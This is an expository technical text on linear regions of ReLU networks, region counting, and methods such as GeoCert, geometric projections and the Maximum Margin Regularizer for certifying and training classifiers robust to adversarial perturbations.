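Theorists have often counted linear regions because the count measures how complicated a function a network can compute. In the worst case, every unit in a new layer splits every region that the earlier layers made, and the count grows exponentially with depth. *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019) cites Montúfar and colleagues (2014) for an extensive study of this case, and describes a construction by Telgarsky (2015) that produces a sawtooth function with $2^n$ teeth from $3n + 4$ units. At $n = 20$, 64 units produce more than a million teeth.

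Only very special weights produce such counts. Hanin and Rolnick found that adding random noise with standard deviation 0.1 to the weights and biases of a sawtooth network destroyed most of its structure. At the other extreme, a network whose weights are all zero has one region.

The number of regions in the whole input space also implies little about $d_B$. Millions of regions could be concentrated where there is no data. A network with one hidden unit has only two regions, both unbounded, but $d_B$ is still close to zero at any input near the boundary between them.

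Networks with random weights have far fewer regions than the worst case. Hanin and Rolnick prove that the expected number of regions along a line segment is roughly proportional to the segment's length times the number of units, with no exponential growth in depth. Their intuition is that a pre-activation with a moderate slope cannot oscillate much over its range, so it crosses zero only a few times along the segment, and each unit adds a roughly constant number of region boundaries.

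In higher dimensions, *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (Patel and Montúfar, 2024) bounds the expected number of regions by the number of units raised to the power of the input dimension, under reasonable conditions on the random weights. For 192 units and 784 inputs, this bound is $192^{784}$, far above the trivial limit of $2^{192}$. The bound is informative on a two-dimensional slice, where it is about 37,000. Hanin and Rolnick found about that many regions on a plane through three images of handwritten digits, for a network with three hidden layers of 64 units.

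### The expected distance to the nearest wall

Hanin and Rolnick also prove that the expected $l_2$ distance from a random input to the nearest region boundary is at least a constant divided by $N$. The inputs within $\varepsilon$ of a boundary fill a volume of roughly $2\varepsilon$ times the total boundary area, and the expected boundary area inside a bounded set grows at most in proportion to $N$. If $\varepsilon = c/N$ for a small enough $c$, these inputs therefore fill only part of the set, and a random input has a good chance of being at least $c/N$ from every boundary.

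The theorem assumes that the weights and biases are independent random variables with probability densities, and that the input is uniform over a bounded set. It also requires upper limits on the expected size of each unit's gradient and on the density of each bias. The guaranteed distance shrinks as either limit grows.

These conditions hold for standard random initialisation, but training makes the weights depend on one another and can increase the gradients, and real images are not uniformly distributed. The constant can also be poor, as in the paper's experiments, where the biases start with variance $10^{-6}$, so their density peaks at about 400 and the guarantee is correspondingly weak. The theorem gives only a lower bound, so it doesn't show that regions are small.

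Hanin and Rolnick tested this by training fully connected networks on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, to between 95% and 98% test accuracy. They averaged the distance to the nearest wall over 12 runs, using 10,000 random points whose mean and variance matched the training images. Throughout training, the average stayed roughly between $0.4/N$ and $1.5/N$, which is 0.002 to 0.008 for 192 units. Points taken from the training or test images gave similar results. If the rule holds for 1,024 units, the range is 0.0004 to 0.0015, a little below the uniform model's value of 0.002.

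In a small network of depth 4 and width 16, the distances varied over many orders of magnitude, so some inputs had distances much larger than the average and many had much smaller ones. The distribution changed little between initialisation and the twentieth pass through the data.

### How regions change during training

In the same experiments, the average distance first rose quickly and then fell more slowly. The number of regions along lines from the origin through training images started close to $N$, dipped slightly and then recovered. Hanin and Rolnick suggest that the network may learn general patterns while the regions expand and fit individual examples while the regions contract, but they call this speculation.

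The training objective also matters. In *Complexity of Linear Regions in Self-supervised Deep ReLU Networks*, Muthivhi and van Zyl (2026) compared ordinary classifiers with networks trained by SimCLR, which trains a network without labels to give similar outputs for altered copies of the same image. They counted regions on planes through three images from different classes, after 100 passes through the data.

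| Data | Training | Regions on the plane | Mean area | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Classifier | 12,817 | 0.116 | 88.0% |
| MNIST | SimCLR | 4,297 | 0.336 | 83.5% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | Classifier | 78,178 | 0.024 | 80.1% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | SimCLR | 8,080 | 0.214 | 75.7% |

The largest difference in area is about ninefold, or about threefold in width. A plane also makes regions look larger than they are, because the nearest wall to an input may lie off the plane. In 784 dimensions, a random direction is nearly parallel to any given wall, so the distance to the wall along that direction is typically around 28 times the shortest distance.

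A different change appears when training continues long after test accuracy has levelled off. In *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why*, Humayun and colleagues (2024) tracked the density of region boundaries near data points, which they call local complexity, and found that it falls, rises and then falls again. During the second fall, the network starts to resist projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that repeatedly changes the input in the direction that most increases the network's error. They describe the change as a migration of regions because the density rises near the decision boundary while it falls around points further away.

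PGD can miss adversarial examples. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) uses AutoAttack, a more demanding set of attacks, and reports that region migration and robustness appear together. The experiments cover a fully connected network on MNIST at radius 0.03, a small language model trained on Shakespeare at 0.01, and the language model Pythia 160M at 0.001. The geometry is less exact for language models because the transformer layers that Humayun and colleagues measured use GeLU, a smooth relative of the ReLU, and so have no exact linear regions.

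### What local complexity measures

Patel and Montúfar define local complexity in a way that allows them to prove theorems about it. They add Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every bias and let $f(x)$ be the expected area of region boundary per unit volume near $x$. Local complexity is the average of $f$ over the data. Write $t_i$ for the pre-activation of unit $i$ at $x$ and $V_i$ for its weight vector there. If every unit can affect the output, and if one ignores the effect of the noise on earlier layers, their formula becomes

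$$f(x) \approx \sum_{i=1}^N \frac{\|V_i\|_2}{\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}}\, \exp\left(-\frac{t_i^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

The hyperplane of unit $i$ is at distance $|t_i|/\|V_i\|_2$, so the unit adds much to the sum only if that distance is within a few multiples of $\sigma/\|V_i\|_2$. The sum is therefore a smoothed count of nearby walls. If walls fell independently around $x$ with density $f(x)$, the nearest would be about $1/(2f(x))$ away on average. In the uniform model with 1,024 units, where each wall is equally likely to be on either side of $x$, $f$ is 256 and the average distance is again about 0.002. Halving the local complexity would then roughly double a typical $d_B$.

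One weakness of this version of local complexity is that it can fall partly because the weights shrink. Halving a unit's weights and bias leaves its wall in place but halves the unit's contribution at the wall, because $\sigma$ stays fixed. Weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, is associated with lower local complexity. In Patel and Montúfar's MNIST runs, a straight-line fit to a quantity based on the strength of the weight decay explained about 70% of the variation in final local complexity.

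To connect the walls to robustness, Patel and Montúfar use the average size of the network's gradient over the data, which they call total variation. Let $C_l$ be the largest factor by which the layers after layer $l$ can magnify a change. For a network with $L$ layers and a single output, they prove that

$$\text{total variation} \leq \frac{\max_l C_l}{L\,\kappa}\,\bigl(\text{local complexity} + \text{correction terms}\bigr),$$

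where $\kappa$ depends on $\sigma$ and on a cut-off chosen in the proof. Few walls near the data therefore imply small gradients on average, provided the factors $C_l$ do not grow.

Small average gradients rule out adversarial examples only in special cases. The paper proves that they do so for networks with one input variable. To change the class at a point with margin $\gamma$, the output must fall by more than $\gamma$ somewhere in the ball. With one variable, it must pass through every value in between, which adds at least $\gamma$ times the lowest data density in the ball to the total variation. With more variables, the output can drop steeply along a path so narrow that it adds almost nothing to the average gradient, and one such path is enough for an attack.

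In their main experiment, Patel and Montúfar trained a four-layer network with 200 units per layer on 1,000 MNIST images, starting from weights twice the usual size. Late in training, local complexity and total variation fell together and adversarial accuracy rose. When they started from weights of the usual size, local complexity still fell and robustness still rose, but total variation sometimes increased. They attribute the increase to growth in the factors $C_l$, so the bound still holds. But the rise in robustness in the runs where total variation increased needs another explanation, since the gradients had not become smaller.

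These studies show that walls near the data become sparser at about the time networks become more robust. They do not isolate the cause, because long training and weight decay change the slopes and weights as well as the walls.

### Are one-region certificates trivial?

*Training Provably Robust Models by Polyhedral Envelope Regularization* (Liu, Salzmann and Süsstrunk, 2019) objects that the certificates of Croce and colleagues are trivial in practice "because such polytopes are very small even for robust models". It proposes a certificate that uses linear bounds on the output over a whole ball instead of the network's own regions.

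For ordinarily trained networks, the measurements support them. The rule that the average $l_2$ distance to the nearest wall is $0.4/N$ to $1.5/N$ for $N$ hidden units gives 0.0005 to 0.0019 for a network with 800. The $l_\infty$ distance to a wall is never larger than the $l_2$ distance, so the distances would have to grow at least sixteenfold, and possibly several hundredfold, to certify a typical input at $l_\infty$ radius 0.03 from one region. The late fall in local complexity would have to be very large to produce that growth.

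The phrase "even for robust models" matters most for adversarially trained networks, but the effect of adversarial training on region size is much less well documented. Adversarial training is not guaranteed to enlarge regions, because its objective penalises wrong predictions on perturbed inputs but does not penalise units for switching. Robustness does not require large regions either, since adding a hidden unit with zero outgoing weights and a hyperplane very close to $x$ makes $d_B(x)$ almost zero without changing the network's robustness.

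The objection doesn't hold for all robust networks, because training can enlarge the regions directly. On the traffic-sign network of Croce and colleagues, the one-region calculation gave the exact minimal perturbation for nearly every test image. Liu and colleagues grant that other certifiers can prove robustness for networks trained with Croce and colleagues' penalty. A fair version of their objection is that one-region bounds are too small to be useful unless training has enlarged the regions.

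### Walls where little changes

The added unit with zero outgoing weights is an extreme case of something common. At some walls the slope of the network changes sharply, and at others it hardly changes, but $d_B$ depends only on where the walls are. In a network with one hidden layer, switching unit $i$ changes the gradient of the margin $f_c - f_s$ by

$$\pm\left(W^{(2)}_{ci} - W^{(2)}_{si}\right) W^{(1)}_i.$$

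If the unit's outgoing weights to the two classes are nearly equal, crossing its wall makes almost no difference to the comparison between them.

The two-input network from the earlier sections shows the effect at $P = (1, 0.5)$, where the one-region $l_2$ certificate is exact. If we add a hidden unit $\max(0, x_1 - 1.01)$ with weight $\eta$ in $f_2$, the unit is off at $P$ and its wall is 0.01 away.

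| Weight $\eta$ | One-region certificate | Minimal perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| no added unit | 0.447 | 0.447 |
| 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.447 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 0.166 |

With $\eta = 0.001$, the certificate is about 45 times too small because of a unit that barely affects the scores. With $\eta = 5$, that unit's wall matters a great deal. The local guarantee of Hein and Andriushchenko, which divides the margin by the steepest slope in a ball, distinguishes the two cases, giving 0.447 for the small weight and 0.158 for the large one. However, finding the steepest slope is much harder in a large network than in this example.

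In wide random networks, most walls probably resemble the harmless one. The gradient of a network with one hidden layer is a sum with one term for each unit that is on. If 512 units are on and their terms have similar sizes and random directions, each term is about $1/\sqrt{512}$, or 4%, of the size of the whole gradient. Crossing a wall switches one unit, so it changes the gradient very little, although the changes can add up over many walls.

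*Optimal estimates for the ℓ^p-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks* (Dirksen, Finke and colleagues, 2025) gives a more precise result for random networks without biases. If the layers are wide enough, the steepest $l_2$ slope anywhere in the input space is, up to a constant factor, $\sqrt{d \ln(eL)}$ for $d$ inputs and $L$ hidden layers. This formula does not depend on width, so doubling the width doubles the number of units that can create walls but does not change the order of the steepest slope. Going from one hidden layer to ten of the same width gives ten times as many units but increases the estimate only 1.8-fold. The result applies to networks at initialisation, and training can make individual walls much sharper.

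## How much further does a certificate reach by searching neighbouring polytopes?

When the nearest wall is closer to $x$ than the decision boundary, the one-region certificate stops at the wall, even if the class stays the same far beyond it. One can extend the certificate by crossing the wall, computing the affine function on the other side and measuring the distances again. At $R = (2, -0.2)$ in the two-input network, a single crossing raises the certified $l_2$ radius from 0.2 to 0.626, the exact robust radius. On real networks, the gain depends on how many regions lie between the input and the decision boundary.

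### Crossing a wall

Suppose the nearest wall of $Q(x)$ belongs to unit $i$ of layer $l$. Barring coincidences in the weights, only that unit changes state at the wall, so flipping the $i$-th diagonal entry of $\Sigma^{(l)}$ between 0 and 1 gives the neighbouring region's activation pattern. The recursion for $V$ and $a$ then gives that region's inequalities and class scores. Only the layers after $l$ need recomputing, so the hyperplane of unit $i$ is unchanged, and its inequality is reversed in the new region.

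In a network with one hidden layer, all the other hyperplanes stay in place too, and only the class scores change. In a deeper network, the hyperplanes of later units can move.

Flipping a unit gives a neighbour only if the unit's hyperplane is a wall of the current polytope. The extra unit with pre-activation $x_1 + 1$ from the earlier example has no wall on the upper-right quadrant. Switching it off there would require both $x_1 \geq 0$ and $x_1 \leq -1$, so no input has the resulting pattern. If several units share a wall, they switch together, so flipping just one doesn't give the neighbour.

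### Checking up to five neighbours

Croce and colleagues use this step to improve their one-region bounds. They sort the hyperplanes of $Q(x)$ by distance, taking the pixel limits into account. They track a lower bound $l$, the distance to the nearest hyperplane not yet crossed, and $u$, the smallest distance to a decision boundary found so far. While $l < u$, they cross the nearest hyperplane, flip its unit, lower $u$ if the new region has a closer decision boundary, and add the new region's hyperplanes to the list. They then raise $l$ to the distance of the next hyperplane. If $u$ is smaller than that distance, $u$ is the exact distance to the nearest decision boundary. They stop after five neighbours and present the procedure as a sketch that leaves out several special cases.

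At $R$, the search starts with $l = 0.2$ and $u = 1$. Crossing $x_2 = 0$ lowers $u$ to 0.626. The next hyperplane, $x_1 = 0$, is 2 away, so 0.626 is exact.

The gains on real networks were smaller. The table gives average certified $l_2$ radii for networks with 1,024 hidden units that Croce and colleagues had trained to have large regions. The last column is the bound from Wong and Kolter's convex relaxation.

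| Data | Hidden layers | One region | Up to five neighbours | Relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1 | 0.22 | 0.29 | 0.69 |
| MNIST | 10 | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.48 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 1 | 0.30 | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 10 | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.68 |

Searching neighbouring polytopes extends the certificate's reach by between 6% and 37%, but the relaxation still reaches further in every row. On the traffic-sign networks, the averages did not change because searching one region already gave the exact answer for nearly every image.

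The uniform model from the previous section suggests why searching five neighbours adds so little. With one hidden layer, a ball that crosses six hyperplanes meets at least seven regions, so five neighbours can extend the bound at most to the sixth-nearest hyperplane. If the distances to 1,024 hyperplanes are uniform on $[0, 2]$, the sixth is on average six times as far away as the first, at 0.012 instead of 0.002. But if training has moved the hyperplanes at least 0.2 away and the distances are uniform on $[0.2, 2]$, the sixth is on average only slightly further away than the first, at about 0.211 instead of 0.202.

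### GeoCert: the nearest face first

Jordan and colleagues search without a fixed limit. Their algorithm, GeoCert, keeps a queue of faces ordered by distance from $x$:

1. Take the part of $Q(x)$ where the network predicts class $c$, and put each of its faces in the queue.
2. Remove the nearest face from the queue.
3. If that face lies on the decision boundary, stop. Its distance is the size of the minimal perturbation.
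4. Otherwise, open the region on the other side (if it is new), add its faces to the queue and go back to step 2.

Each distance is measured to a face, which is bounded by other walls, so the simple formula for the distance to a hyperplane is not enough. Computing it takes a linear program for $l_1$ or $l_\infty$, or a quadratic program for $l_2$.

Here is the run at $R$ in $l_2$:

| Step | Faces in the queue | Action |
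|---|---|---|
| 1 | wall $x_2 = 0$ at 0.2; decision face $x_1 = 3$ at 1; wall $x_1 = 0$ at 2 | Remove the wall at 0.2 and open the upper-right region |
| 2 | decision face $x_1 + 2x_2 = 3$ at 0.626; decision face $x_1 = 3$ at 1; two walls on $x_1 = 0$ at 2 and 2.01 | Remove the decision face at 0.626 and stop |

The algorithm is correct because faces leave the queue in order of distance. Suppose GeoCert has just opened a region, and let $y$ be the point closest to $x$ on one of its new faces. The segment from $x$ to $y$ must leave the previously explored area through a face that was already in the queue, and that face is no further from $x$ than $y$ is. Since GeoCert always removes the closest face in the queue, no new face can be closer than the one it removed to open the region. The first decision face to leave the queue is therefore the nearest one. Until then, the distance to the face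 at the front of the queue is a certified radius, so stopping the search early still gives a valid bound.

This argument also relies on the regions forming a polyhedral complex. A brick wall with staggered rows is not one, because part of a brick's face can touch another brick while the rest lies on the outer boundary. With regions like these, the algorithm would have to cut faces into pieces, possibly very many. Jordan and colleagues construct $k$ polytopes in $\mathbb{R}^d$, each with just two inequalities, whose union has a boundary of at least order $k^{d-1}$ convex pieces. In a polyhedral complex, a face belongs to at most two regions and lies either wholly inside the union or wholly on its boundary, so the number of boundary pieces cannot exceed the total number of inequalities. The search can also ignore regions that touch only in a set of dimension $d-2$ or less, such as a corner,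 because a ball cannot pass from one to the other through that contact alone.

#### Using the margin to skip regions

Ordered by distance alone, GeoCert must open every region that comes closer to $x$ than the decision boundary does. Many of these lie in directions where the network is very confident and the boundary must be far away. Jordan and colleagues make use of this by replacing the distance with

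$$\phi(y) = \|y - x\|_p + \min_{s \neq c} \frac{f_c(y) - f_s(y)}{L_s},$$

where $L_s$ is an upper bound on how fast the margin $f_c - f_s$ can change per unit of distance. They call this a potential. From $y$, an attacker must still travel at least the second term to reach the boundary, so $\phi(y)$ is a lower bound on the length of any route through $y$.

The order of removal remains valid because $\phi$ never decreases along a ray from $x$. Moving outwards by $t$ adds $t$ to the first term and can reduce the second by at most $t$. The second term is zero on the nearest decision face, so the algorithm still returns the true distance.

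The potential gives a certificate before the search opens any neighbour, since $\phi(x)$ is a lower bound. At $R$, with $L = \sqrt5$, this bound is 0.447, and the potential of the wall $x_2 = 0$ is already 0.626, the exact answer. The potential can also reduce the number of regions the search opens. At the input $(0.3, 1)$, the decision boundary is 0.313 away and the wall $x_1 = 0$ is 0.3 away, so a search by distance opens the region behind that wall first. But the wall's potential is 0.583, so a search by potential reaches the decision face first and never opens that region.

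However, the calculation for each face becomes harder. The minimum over rival classes is not convex, so GeoCert must solve one program per rival. A variant reduces the number of these programs by assigning a potential to each region instead of each face.

Any known adversarial example also speeds up the search. If an attack has found one at distance $U$, GeoCert can ignore every face further away than $U$. It can also skip units that are stable in the ball of radius $U$, because their activation boundaries don't cross it.

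#### Results on small networks

Jordan and colleagues tested GeoCert on 128 MNIST images, using small networks that tell ones from sevens. They compared it with integer programming, which gives the whole problem to a general solver, and with Fast-Lip, a quick lower bound from *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* that is based on slopes.

| Hidden layers | Norm | Fast-Lip bound | Exact distance | GeoCert time | Integer programming time |
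|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 50, 10 | $l_\infty$ | 0.136 | 0.191 | 1.3 s | 0.9 s |
| 10, 50, 10 | $l_2$ | 1.289 | 1.555 | 4.8 s | 4.0 s |
| 20, 20 | $l_\infty$ | 0.132 | 0.187 | 4.0 s | 0.7 s |
| 20, 20 | $l_2$ | 1.319 | 1.607 | 21.9 s | 5.8 s |

The exact $l_\infty$ distances are about 40% larger than the Fast-Lip bounds, which took about a hundredth of a second to compute. GeoCert was slightly slower than integer programming on the network with 70 hidden units and four to six times slower on the one with 40. The number of units therefore doesn't reliably predict how hard the search is. The network with 70 units has only ten in its first layer, which may help to explain its shorter times.

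GeoCert does better than integer programming when both run out of time. On a network with three hidden layers of 20 units, neither exact method could finish within five minutes per image. In the five examples listed, GeoCert's lower bound was 3% to 28% above Fast-Lip's and also above the bound from integer programming. The comparison with integer programming favours GeoCert somewhat, because the integer program tested only a coarse list of radii (0.5, 1, 2, 4 and so on), so its bound could not fall between them.

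The exact distances can also be used to check attacks. The closest adversarial examples that GeoCert found had $l_2$ distances from the original inputs that were on average 31.6% smaller than those from the Carlini-Wagner attack.

### Projections in place of convex programs

Most of GeoCert's running time goes into solving convex programs. *Fast Geometric Projections for Local Robustness Certification* (Fromherz, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2020) avoids them by measuring the distance to the whole hyperplane that contains a face, rather than to the face itself. This distance is simply $|g(x)|/\|w\|_q$, which graphics processors can compute for many units at once. The hyperplane is never further away than the face, so the method may search regions outside the chosen radius, but it cannot miss one within it.

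The basic version checks whether the network is robust at $x$ within a fixed radius $\varepsilon$. In each region, it first looks for a decision hyperplane within $\varepsilon$ of $x$. If it finds one, it evaluates the network at the projection of $x$ onto that hyperplane. If the class there is different or tied, it returns "not robust". If the class is unchanged, the projected point lies outside the region, and it returns "unknown". If no decision hyperplane is within $\varepsilon$, it flips each unit whose hyperplane is within $\varepsilon$ and queues the resulting activation patterns. When the queue is empty, it returns "robust".

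A "robust" answer is reliable because an adversarial example $z$ within $\varepsilon$ would have led to a different answer. The segment from $x$ to such a $z$ passes through a chain of regions, each differing from the last in one unit. Every wall the segment crosses is within $\varepsilon$ of $x$, so the method would have queued every region in the chain. In the last region, a decision hyperplane separates $x$ from $z$ or passes through $z$, so it is also within $\varepsilon$ of $x$. The method would have found this hyperplane and returned "not robust" or "unknown".

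At $R$ the method gives the right answer on both sides of 0.626:

- **Radius 0.5.** In the starting region, the decision hyperplane $x_1 = 3$ is 1 away, too far to matter. The wall $x_2 = 0$ is 0.2 away, so the method queues the upper-right region. There the decision hyperplane is 0.626 away, and the wall $x_1 = 0$ is 2 away. The queue is empty, so the answer is "robust".
- **Radius 0.7.** The search opens the same two regions, but 0.626 is now within the radius. The projected point is $(2.28, 0.36)$, where both scores are 3, so the answer is "not robust".

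The method can return "unknown" even when an input is robust. The earlier class 2 input $(3.5, 0.5)$ is 0.707 from the decision boundary's corner at $(3, 0)$ and is robust at radius 0.69. But the hyperplane $x_1 + 2x_2 = 3$ is only 0.671 away, and the input's projection onto it is $(3.2, -0.1)$. The method returns "unknown" because this projection lies in the next quadrant, where $f_2 = 3.2$ still exceeds $f_1 = 3$.

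At radius 0.72 the input is not robust, but the answer is the same. Searching further does not help, because in the lower-right region the projection onto $x_1 = 3$ is $(3, 0.5)$, where the network also predicts class 2. GeoCert handles this input correctly because it measures the distance to the two pieces of the boundary that actually exist, both of which end at the corner.

Fromherz and colleagues found that, on real networks, continuing after an inconclusive projection roughly halved the number of "unknown" answers, because the search often found an adversarial example later.

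#### Timings

The experiments tested 100 inputs per network at $l_2$ radius 0.25, with a limit of 120 seconds per input. The MNIST networks were trained adversarially. The Fashion-MNIST networks were trained with MMR, a penalty from Croce and colleagues that enlarges the linear regions.

| Network (layers × units) | Projections: median time | Robust / not robust / unknown / timed out | GeoCert: median time | GeoCert: timed out |
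|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 3 × 20 | 0.012 s | 87 / 8 / 4 / 1 | 10.99 s | 9 |
| MNIST, 6 × 20 | 0.174 s | 79 / 9 / 5 / 7 | 78.93 s | 42 |
| MNIST, 9 × 20 | 7.389 s | 44 / 16 / 3 / 37 | over 120 s | 80 |
| MNIST, 3 × 40 | 6.712 s | 54 / 6 / 3 / 37 | over 120 s | 73 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 4 × 200 | 0.025 s | 81 / 14 / 4 / 1 | 54.85 s | 41 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 6 × 200 | 0.087 s | 66 / 12 / 3 / 19 | over 120 s | 67 |
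| Fashion-MNIST, 20 × 100 | 0.057 s | 86 / 7 / 7 / 0 | over 120 s | 50 |

On the smallest network, projections were about 900 times faster than GeoCert and left five inputs undecided. They proved 82% of the inputs correct and robust, and attacks showed that at most 84% were. Integer programming settled 67 inputs on this network within the limit and none on the others. Part of the speed difference probably comes from the graphics processor, which suits projections much better than it suits quadratic programs.

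The method also scaled to a convolutional network that classifies small colour photographs and was trained to keep its units stable. It gave a definite answer for all 100 inputs at $l_2$ radius 0.1, with a median time of 0.058 seconds. But only 27% of the inputs were both correctly classified and robust, and Fromherz and colleagues note that this kind of training lowered accuracy.

In $l_\infty$, at radius 0.01, the projection method was still roughly 30 to 130 times faster than GeoCert, but it was worse at finding adversarial examples. On the 3 × 20 MNIST network, GeoCert found five non-robust inputs, while the projection method found none and returned "unknown" for six. The nearest point on a hyperplane is not always unique in $l_\infty$, and the method checks only one of them.

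A version with a priority queue returns a lower bound when the search cannot finish. Fromherz and colleagues ran it for 60 seconds per input on three Fashion-MNIST networks with 2,000 to 3,000 hidden units. The average certified $l_2$ radius was between 0.083 and 0.134, compared with 0.021 to 0.092 for FastLin, a relaxation that took less than two seconds. If Hanin and Rolnick's rule that the nearest wall is at most $1.5/N$ away applied to these networks, one region would certify a radius of about 0.0005 for the largest network. The search would then have extended the certified radius more than a hundredfold, though it would remain well below the 0.25 used in the main tests.

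### How many regions does a ball meet?

A method that proves robustness region by region must check every region that intersects the ball, except those it can rule out by other means, such as GeoCert's potential. The projection method also examines activation patterns that no input produces, or whose regions lie outside the ball. Faster geometric computations reduce the time spent on each region but not the number of regions.

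That number can grow very fast with the radius. Suppose $k$ hyperplanes cross an $l_2$ ball of radius $r$ around $x$, at distances $d_1, \dots, d_k$, and meet at right angles. To enter the region where a set $S$ of units has flipped, one must move $d_i$ along the normal of each of them, which takes a distance of $\sqrt{\sum_{i \in S} d_i^2}$. The ball meets the region if this is less than $r$. If the distances are uniform on $[0, r]$, the expected number of regions is

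$$\sum_{j=0}^{k} \binom{k}{j} \frac{\pi^{j/2}}{2^j\,\Gamma(j/2+1)},$$

where the fraction is the probability that a given set of $j$ units satisfies the condition. In the uniform model with 1,024 units, this gives:

| Radius | Hyperplanes crossing the ball | Expected number of regions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 5 | 21 |
| 0.05 | 26 | about 130,000 |
| 0.1 | 51 | about 360 million |

The hyperplanes in real networks are not perpendicular, and in deeper networks they bend, so these figures are only a rough guide. They still show how a search can finish almost at once at one radius and be infeasible at twice that radius. Searching five neighbours would not cover even the smallest ball in the table.

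Fromherz and colleagues found similar growth in running time as networks get larger. Going from 20 to 40 units in each of three layers raised the median time about 560-fold and the number of timeouts from 1 to 37. The MMR-trained network with four layers of 200 units has almost seven times as many units as the 3 × 40 network, but its median time was over 250 times shorter. We would expect a shorter time if fewer walls cross the ball, but the networks were trained on different images, so region size may not explain all of the difference.

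Searching more cleverly helps to some extent. Fromherz and colleagues report that a later variant of GeoCert by Lim, Urtasun and Yumer, which explores the network hierarchically, is up to ten times faster than the original. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Just-in-Time Piecewise-Linear Semantics for ReLU-type Networks*, propose a method that keeps upper and lower bounds on the network's output and splits the input space with a new hyperplane only where those bounds leave the question open. If its budget runs out before the question is settled, it returns "unknown". They have tested it only in a small prototype.

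### Listing and counting all the regions

Some applications need every region in a given domain. *Hyperlyve* (Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues, 2026) lists these regions to prove that control systems are stable. It goes through the network layer by layer. The regions formed by one layer are parents, and the next layer divides each parent independently of the others, so many processor cores can work in parallel without comparing results. Within a parent, the search crosses faces from region to region, as GeoCert does.

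The largest test of Hyperlyve used a control network with 8 inputs and two hidden layers of 256 units. On a 64-core processor, Hyperlyve listed the network's 6,370,164 regions in 940 seconds, while two competing tools, RPM and Relucent, failed to finish within an hour. On an ACAS Xu network, the kind that Katz and colleagues verified, Hyperlyve found 39,835 regions in 8 seconds, while the other tools took 350 and 1,212 seconds. That count is far below the theoretical limit of $2^{300}$. RPM was slightly faster on two smaller networks with only a few hundred regions each.

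The method depends on the number of inputs being small, and these networks have at most 8. It finds the faces of a region with Quickhull, whose worst-case running time for $m$ inequalities in $p$ dimensions is of order $m^{\lfloor p/2 \rfloor}$. For an image with 784 pixels, the exponent would be 392. Yarbrough and colleagues expect linear programs to become the better choice as the dimension grows. Even at Hyperlyve's rate of about 6,800 regions per second in 8 dimensions, processing the 360 million regions in the model above would take around 15 hours for a single image.

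The number of regions a search will face is hard to compute in advance. Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, prove that counting the regions of a network with one hidden layer is #P-hard. #P is the class of problems that count the solutions to NP problems, and researchers generally believe that its hardest members have no polynomial-time algorithm. For networks with two or more hidden layers, they show that, under common assumptions, no polynomial-time algorithm can even approximate the count to within an exponential factor. Polynomial memory is enough to compute the count under three of the six definitions of a region that they compare.

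The number of linear regions depends on whether they are defined by activation pattern or by affine function. For example, one network with two inputs and six hidden units computes $\max(-y, \min(0, -x))$. It has seven activation patterns, five of which fill a two-dimensional area, but the function has only three affine pieces. A search by activation pattern would therefore cross walls between regions on which the network computes the same affine function. Merging those regions first would shorten the search, but recognising them can be difficult. Stargalla and colleagues prove that with two or more hidden layers it is NP-hard to decide whether a network has more than one affine piece. Deciding whether it has more than one activation pattern is easy, because any first-layer unit with non-zero weights switches somewhere, but it is hard to tell whether the switches affect the output.

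These hardness results concern the whole input space. A certificate involves only the regions that meet one ball, but counting those is no easier in general, because a large enough ball meets every region. For a particular network and input, the practical way to find out whether a search will finish is usually to run it with a time limit.

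## How does training push region boundaries and decision boundaries away from the data?

A search across polytopes does not change the network, and it becomes slow when many walls are close to the input. Croce and colleagues instead add a penalty to the training loss, which they call the Maximum Margin Regularizer (MMR). The penalty is positive when a training input is too close to a wall of its region or to the decision boundary, so gradient descent moves both away from the input.

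### The penalty

For a training input $x$ with true label $y$, the penalty is

$$\text{MMR}(x) = h\bigl(d_B(x)/\gamma_B\bigr) + h\bigl(\bar d_D(x)/\gamma_D\bigr), \qquad h(t) = \max(0,\ 1 - t).$$

The bar marks a signed version of $d_D$, which compares the true class with its rivals instead of the predicted class:

$$\bar d_D(x) = \min_{s \neq y} \frac{f_y(x) - f_s(x)}{\left\|V_y^{(L+1)} - V_s^{(L+1)}\right\|_q}.$$

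This is positive if the network classifies $x$ correctly and negative if it does not. Training then minimises the average over the training set of

$$\text{CE}(f(x), y) + \lambda\,\text{MMR}(x),$$

where CE is cross-entropy, the standard classification loss, which is small when the network gives the true class a high probability.

The sign of the distance matters for inputs that the network misclassifies. The two-input network predicts class 2 at $(3.5, 0.5)$, where $d_D$ is 0.671. Suppose the true label is class 1 and $\gamma_D = 0.5$. A penalty on the unsigned distance would be zero because 0.671 exceeds $\gamma_D$, even though the input is on the wrong side of the decision hyperplane. The signed distance is $-0.671$, so the second term is $1 + 0.671/0.5 \approx 2.34$, and reducing it moves the boundary towards the input and then past it.

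Each term is a hinge that falls linearly as the distance grows and stays at zero once the distance reaches $\gamma$, so inputs that are already far enough from both kinds of boundary add nothing. Liu and colleagues use a similar hinge in their regulariser and argue that it avoids over-regularising the network, whereas the training loss of Wong and Kolter still penalises inputs that are already robust enough. Liu and colleagues also tried adding a hinge to that loss and saw no improvement. They attribute this to the hinge acting on differences between scores, whose size varies from input to input, so no single threshold suits every input. A threshold on distance avoids this problem because distance has the same scale at every input.

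Because the penalty is based on distances, training also cannot reduce it by rescaling the network's weights. Doubling all the class scores lowers the cross-entropy of correctly classified inputs but leaves $\bar d_D$ unchanged. Doubling a hidden unit's incoming weights and bias leaves its wall in place, so $d_B$ doesn't change.

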